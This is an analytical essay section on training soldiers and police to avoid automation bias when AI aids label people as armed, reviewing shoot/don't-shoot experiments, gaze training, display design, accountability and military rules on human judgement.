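Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The later experiment contradicts this only if "prevent" means "reduce", since two students still followed the wrong diagnosis after experiencing an early failure. Soldiers who see many staged failures may instead start to ignore a good aid. Instructors could limit this risk by telling them afterwards how much more often the aid failed in training than it does in use.

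### Practising holding fire

Some people recognise a friend and fire anyway, as many students seem to have done in the doorway experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Practice with a failing aid does not help them, but response-inhibition training is meant to. People practise stopping a response in computer tasks, in the hope that they will also find it easier to stop a trigger pull. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff made a strong claim for this approach in the title of their 2015 paper, *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*.

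A later randomised trial, *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, did not confirm this. It tested an online version of the training that the researchers had adapted to military shooting decisions. The training improved results on the flanker task, a computer test in which people respond to one symbol and ignore those beside it, but not on a shoot/don't-shoot task. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The training is cheap, but on this evidence an army should not rely on it to protect civilians.

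The police training concept *When failure is not an option* favours practice that closely resembles the job over general "brain training" of this sort. One example of realistic practice is force-on-force training, in which people fight live opponents using non-lethal ammunition. Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, report that 7 of 24 military personnel shot an unarmed person before such training and none did afterwards. All 24 still shot the armed attacker.

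The published significance test seems to count 17 people as having changed their behaviour instead of seven, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Even with seven changes, all in the same direction, chance would produce such a result less than 2% of the time. The lack of a randomised control group, which Biggs and colleagues acknowledge, is a more serious weakness, because people often do better the second time they take a test, whatever training they have had in between.

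### Watching the hands

Heusler and Sutter gave 60 police cadets a live-fire test before and after 90 minutes of training. The control group of 25 did traditional practice in hitting shapes quickly and accurately. The other 35 learned to watch a suspect's hands and hips, to keep the pistol low, and to decide whether photographs of people showed a threat.

| | Gaze training (35 cadets) | Traditional training (25 cadets) |
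|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, before and after | 67%, 96% | 68%, 88% |
| Armed suspect: cadets who improved, got worse | 12, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Unarmed suspect: cadets who improved, got worse | 9, 1 | 10, 2 |
| Average time to first shot, before and after | 1,083 ms, 820 ms | 780 ms, 743 ms |
| Average time to first hit, before and after | 1,330 ms, 1,155 ms | 961 ms, 882 ms |

Gaze training helped cadets shoot when they should. Judging from the published counts, the number who correctly shot the armed man rose from 23 of 35 to all 35. But gaze training did not reduce wrong shots at the unarmed man any more than traditional training did. Both groups improved, probably because they had already taken the test once. Repeating the test could also explain some of the improvement after force-on-force training.

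Heusler and Sutter assigned whole classes, not individual cadets, to each kind of training. The gaze group started out slower, so it had more room to speed up. Nine cadets in the other group are missing a second test because of technical faults. Heusler and Sutter did not test the cadets again weeks later, so the effect may have faded.

*Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* repeated an earlier study of similar training, this time with second-year cadets. Both groups made almost perfect decisions, so gaze training had little room to improve them, but it did improve how the cadets carried out their response. A harder test, with ambiguous objects or poor light, would better show whether the training improves decisions.

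The habit of watching hands should help an officer reject a false "armed" label, because she would find the evidence against it there. It would not help her notice a second man whom her display hasn't marked, and might make her less likely to see him.

### Keeping the muzzle low

Holding a pistol low keeps it from blocking the officer's view of the suspect's hands. Raising it also takes time, during which she may see that the suspect is holding a phone. In a simulator experiment that Paul Taylor published in 2021 and Heusler and Sutter cite, holding the muzzle low reduced wrong shots and slowed responses only slightly.

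Results from their own cadets give some idea of that time. After gaze training, cadets held their pistols at eye level for an average of a quarter of a second before firing, while the traditional group held theirs there for about six seconds. The gaze group fired 77 milliseconds later on average and landed its first hit 273 milliseconds later. The 273-millisecond delay matters because a suspect can raise a gun and fire in little more time than that. However, both delays were larger before the training, so the low muzzle may not have caused them.

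Keeping the muzzle low gives someone with an aiming aid back some of the time to reconsider that a faster sight takes away. But Rapid Target Acquisition lets soldiers fire from the hip, so keeping the rifle low no longer delays their shots. If the display is inside the rifle's sight, a soldier still has to raise the rifle to read it.

### What West Point can show about training

West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI can help people use it better, but say they cannot prove that the cadets' training caused the difference.

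West Point selects its students rather than admitting them at random, and the cadets differed from the civilians in many ways. Of the cadets, 59% had a background in science, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36% of the civilians, and 72% were men, compared with 43%. The cadets also scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI, but they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar.

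In Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice. This gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, because people with more AI background should then have followed wrong advice less often than others in their own group. The difference between cadets and civilians remained, so it may come from some other part of the cadets' education, the kind of person who gets into West Point, or how seriously the cadets took the test.

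The academy could learn more by teaching its AI material to a randomly chosen half of a class and testing everyone before the other half takes the course. The test should also include threats that the aid fails to report, because the existing test could detect only commission errors.

### Changing the display or the procedure

A system can require users to give their own judgement before it shows them advice. In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure overrelied on the AI less often when they had to answer first. But the user has to judge, answer, read the advice and perhaps judge again, which a shooter with half a second cannot do. A display that labels people as they come into view also gives her no chance to form an opinion first.

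The approach suits people who review alerts before anyone sends armed officers. A reviewer could describe a camera image before seeing how the software labeled it. She would still know that the software had flagged the image, unless the system also showed her some unflagged ones. Reviewing those would take some time but would not put anyone in danger.

Another option is to show how uncertain the advice is. This can matter a great deal, at least in theory. Suppose that an "armed" label is right with probability p, and that a wrong shot and a missed threat are equally bad. In the signal-detection model, the shooter's best criterion is then

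c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

For an officer with a d′ of 2, the best criterion is about −0.2 if the label is right 60% of the time, and using it she would fire at about 21% of the unarmed people the label gets wrong. If the label is right 95% of the time, the best criterion is about −1.5, and she would fire at about 68% of the unarmed people it gets wrong. If the display shows both labels as the same red box, she can't tell which criterion to use.

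People don't use such information as well as the model does. Displaying the strength of the aid's evidence made little difference in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, while the best designs got people to verify the output themselves. An officer can't verify much in half a second, nor can she read a percentage and work out what it implies. With practice, she might be able to tell a solid frame from a dashed one. It would be simpler for the display to leave out "armed" labels based on weak evidence, but she would then have to remember that someone without a label could still have a gun.

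Holding people accountable can also reduce both kinds of error, as in the flight-simulator experiment that Cummings cites. But it works by making people check more carefully, which takes time. It could improve an officer's decisions on the way to a scene, such as whether to open the picture attached to an alert, but it is unlikely to help when a suspect's hand moves and the officer has no time to check.

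Police officers already know that they may have to justify a shooting, so more accountability might add little. But if an officer can justify a shooting just by citing an alert that the suspect was armed, she has little reason to check the system. An investigator could instead ask what she did to confirm the alert and what she could see when she fired. Penalties for responding slowly would discourage officers from checking.

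### Training by institutions

The US Army and Navy have trained people in opposite ways to use similar automated missile defences. According to Kahn and colleagues' report on automation bias, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode for Patriot, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills instead of judgement. On the Navy's Aegis ships, several qualified sailors helped identify each aircraft even when the system could do it alone, and a training manual warned that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty.

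Crews from both services have nevertheless shot down aircraft by mistake, and there have been too few of these disasters to show which approach is safer. Extra people are also an expensive safeguard, and a soldier alone with a rifle doesn't have them.

Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations set standards for how well users must understand a system, and consider requalifying users when the system changes. They cite Tesla's December 2023 recall of two million cars over misuse of its driver-assistance software. Tesla sent the cars an update with written notes that drivers could ignore, and no training. Rifle sights that run on software raise the same problem. If an update makes a soldier's display better at finding people but worse at telling phones from guns, her experience with the old version will mislead her.

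### What military rules require

Three sets of rules bear on how armed forces should train people to use these systems, but they do so in general terms.

The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for training in a system's capabilities and limits. Kahn and colleagues still cited that version in May 2026 as the American policy on human oversight. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it applies less clearly to a display that only labels people.

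The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, applies to military AI more broadly. Under it, states should train people who use such systems or approve their use to understand the systems' limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

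In May 2025, the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons produced a draft text for negotiation that would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Kahn and colleagues still cited it as provisional a year later.

None of these rules governs police officers, and they don't define what counts as enough training. An army could claim to meet the Declaration's standard by telling soldiers in a lecture that the aid makes mistakes. The untrained students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment received roughly that warning, and 80% of them overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. A stricter rule would require soldiers to notice false and missing labels in an exercise where the aid fails without warning.

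### Losing the skill of working without an aid

Vallor's worry about deskilling applies to other skills as well as moral judgement, because someone who always has help with a task gets little practice at doing it alone. The usual remedy is regular practice without the aid.

Manzey and colleagues tested this in another experiment, with 56 students. Three groups worked without an aid, then with one for two hours, then without it again. In one of these groups, the aid diagnosed faults and carried out the repair steps once the student had approved them. After the aid was removed, these students were slightly worse at keeping the system stable than they had been at the start, while those who had carried out the steps themselves had improved. The effect was weak, but it may be stronger after months of use than after a few hours in a laboratory.

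None of the groups got worse at diagnosing faults, although the aid had diagnosed every fault for them. The students had kept checking its diagnoses, so they were still practising. This is mild evidence against the strongest version of Vallor's worry. A soldier who examines each person before accepting the aid's label may keep her ability to tell a phone from a gun, though she would presumably lose it if she stopped looking. A fire-control sight that works out how far ahead of a moving target to aim gives its user no practice at judging that distance.

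Kahn and colleagues discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew stalled the aircraft, and some analysts worried that automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying in difficult conditions. But a flood of alerts also made it very hard for the crew to understand what was happening, and one crash is not enough evidence to separate the two causes.

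The evidence on shooters is mostly opinion, such as Dakota Wood's warning about Rapid Target Acquisition. Nobody appears to have measured how well soldiers shoot or identify people without an aid after months of using one.

Training in one skill may do little for another. In Heusler and Sutter's experiment, cadets who practised speed and accuracy improved on an ordinary marksmanship test from 0.56 to 0.72 hits per second, while those who practised watching hands barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.65. A soldier with an aid needs to practise using it, catching its failures and working without it, and still needs to learn when not to shoot. If training hours on the range stay the same, each skill will get less time.
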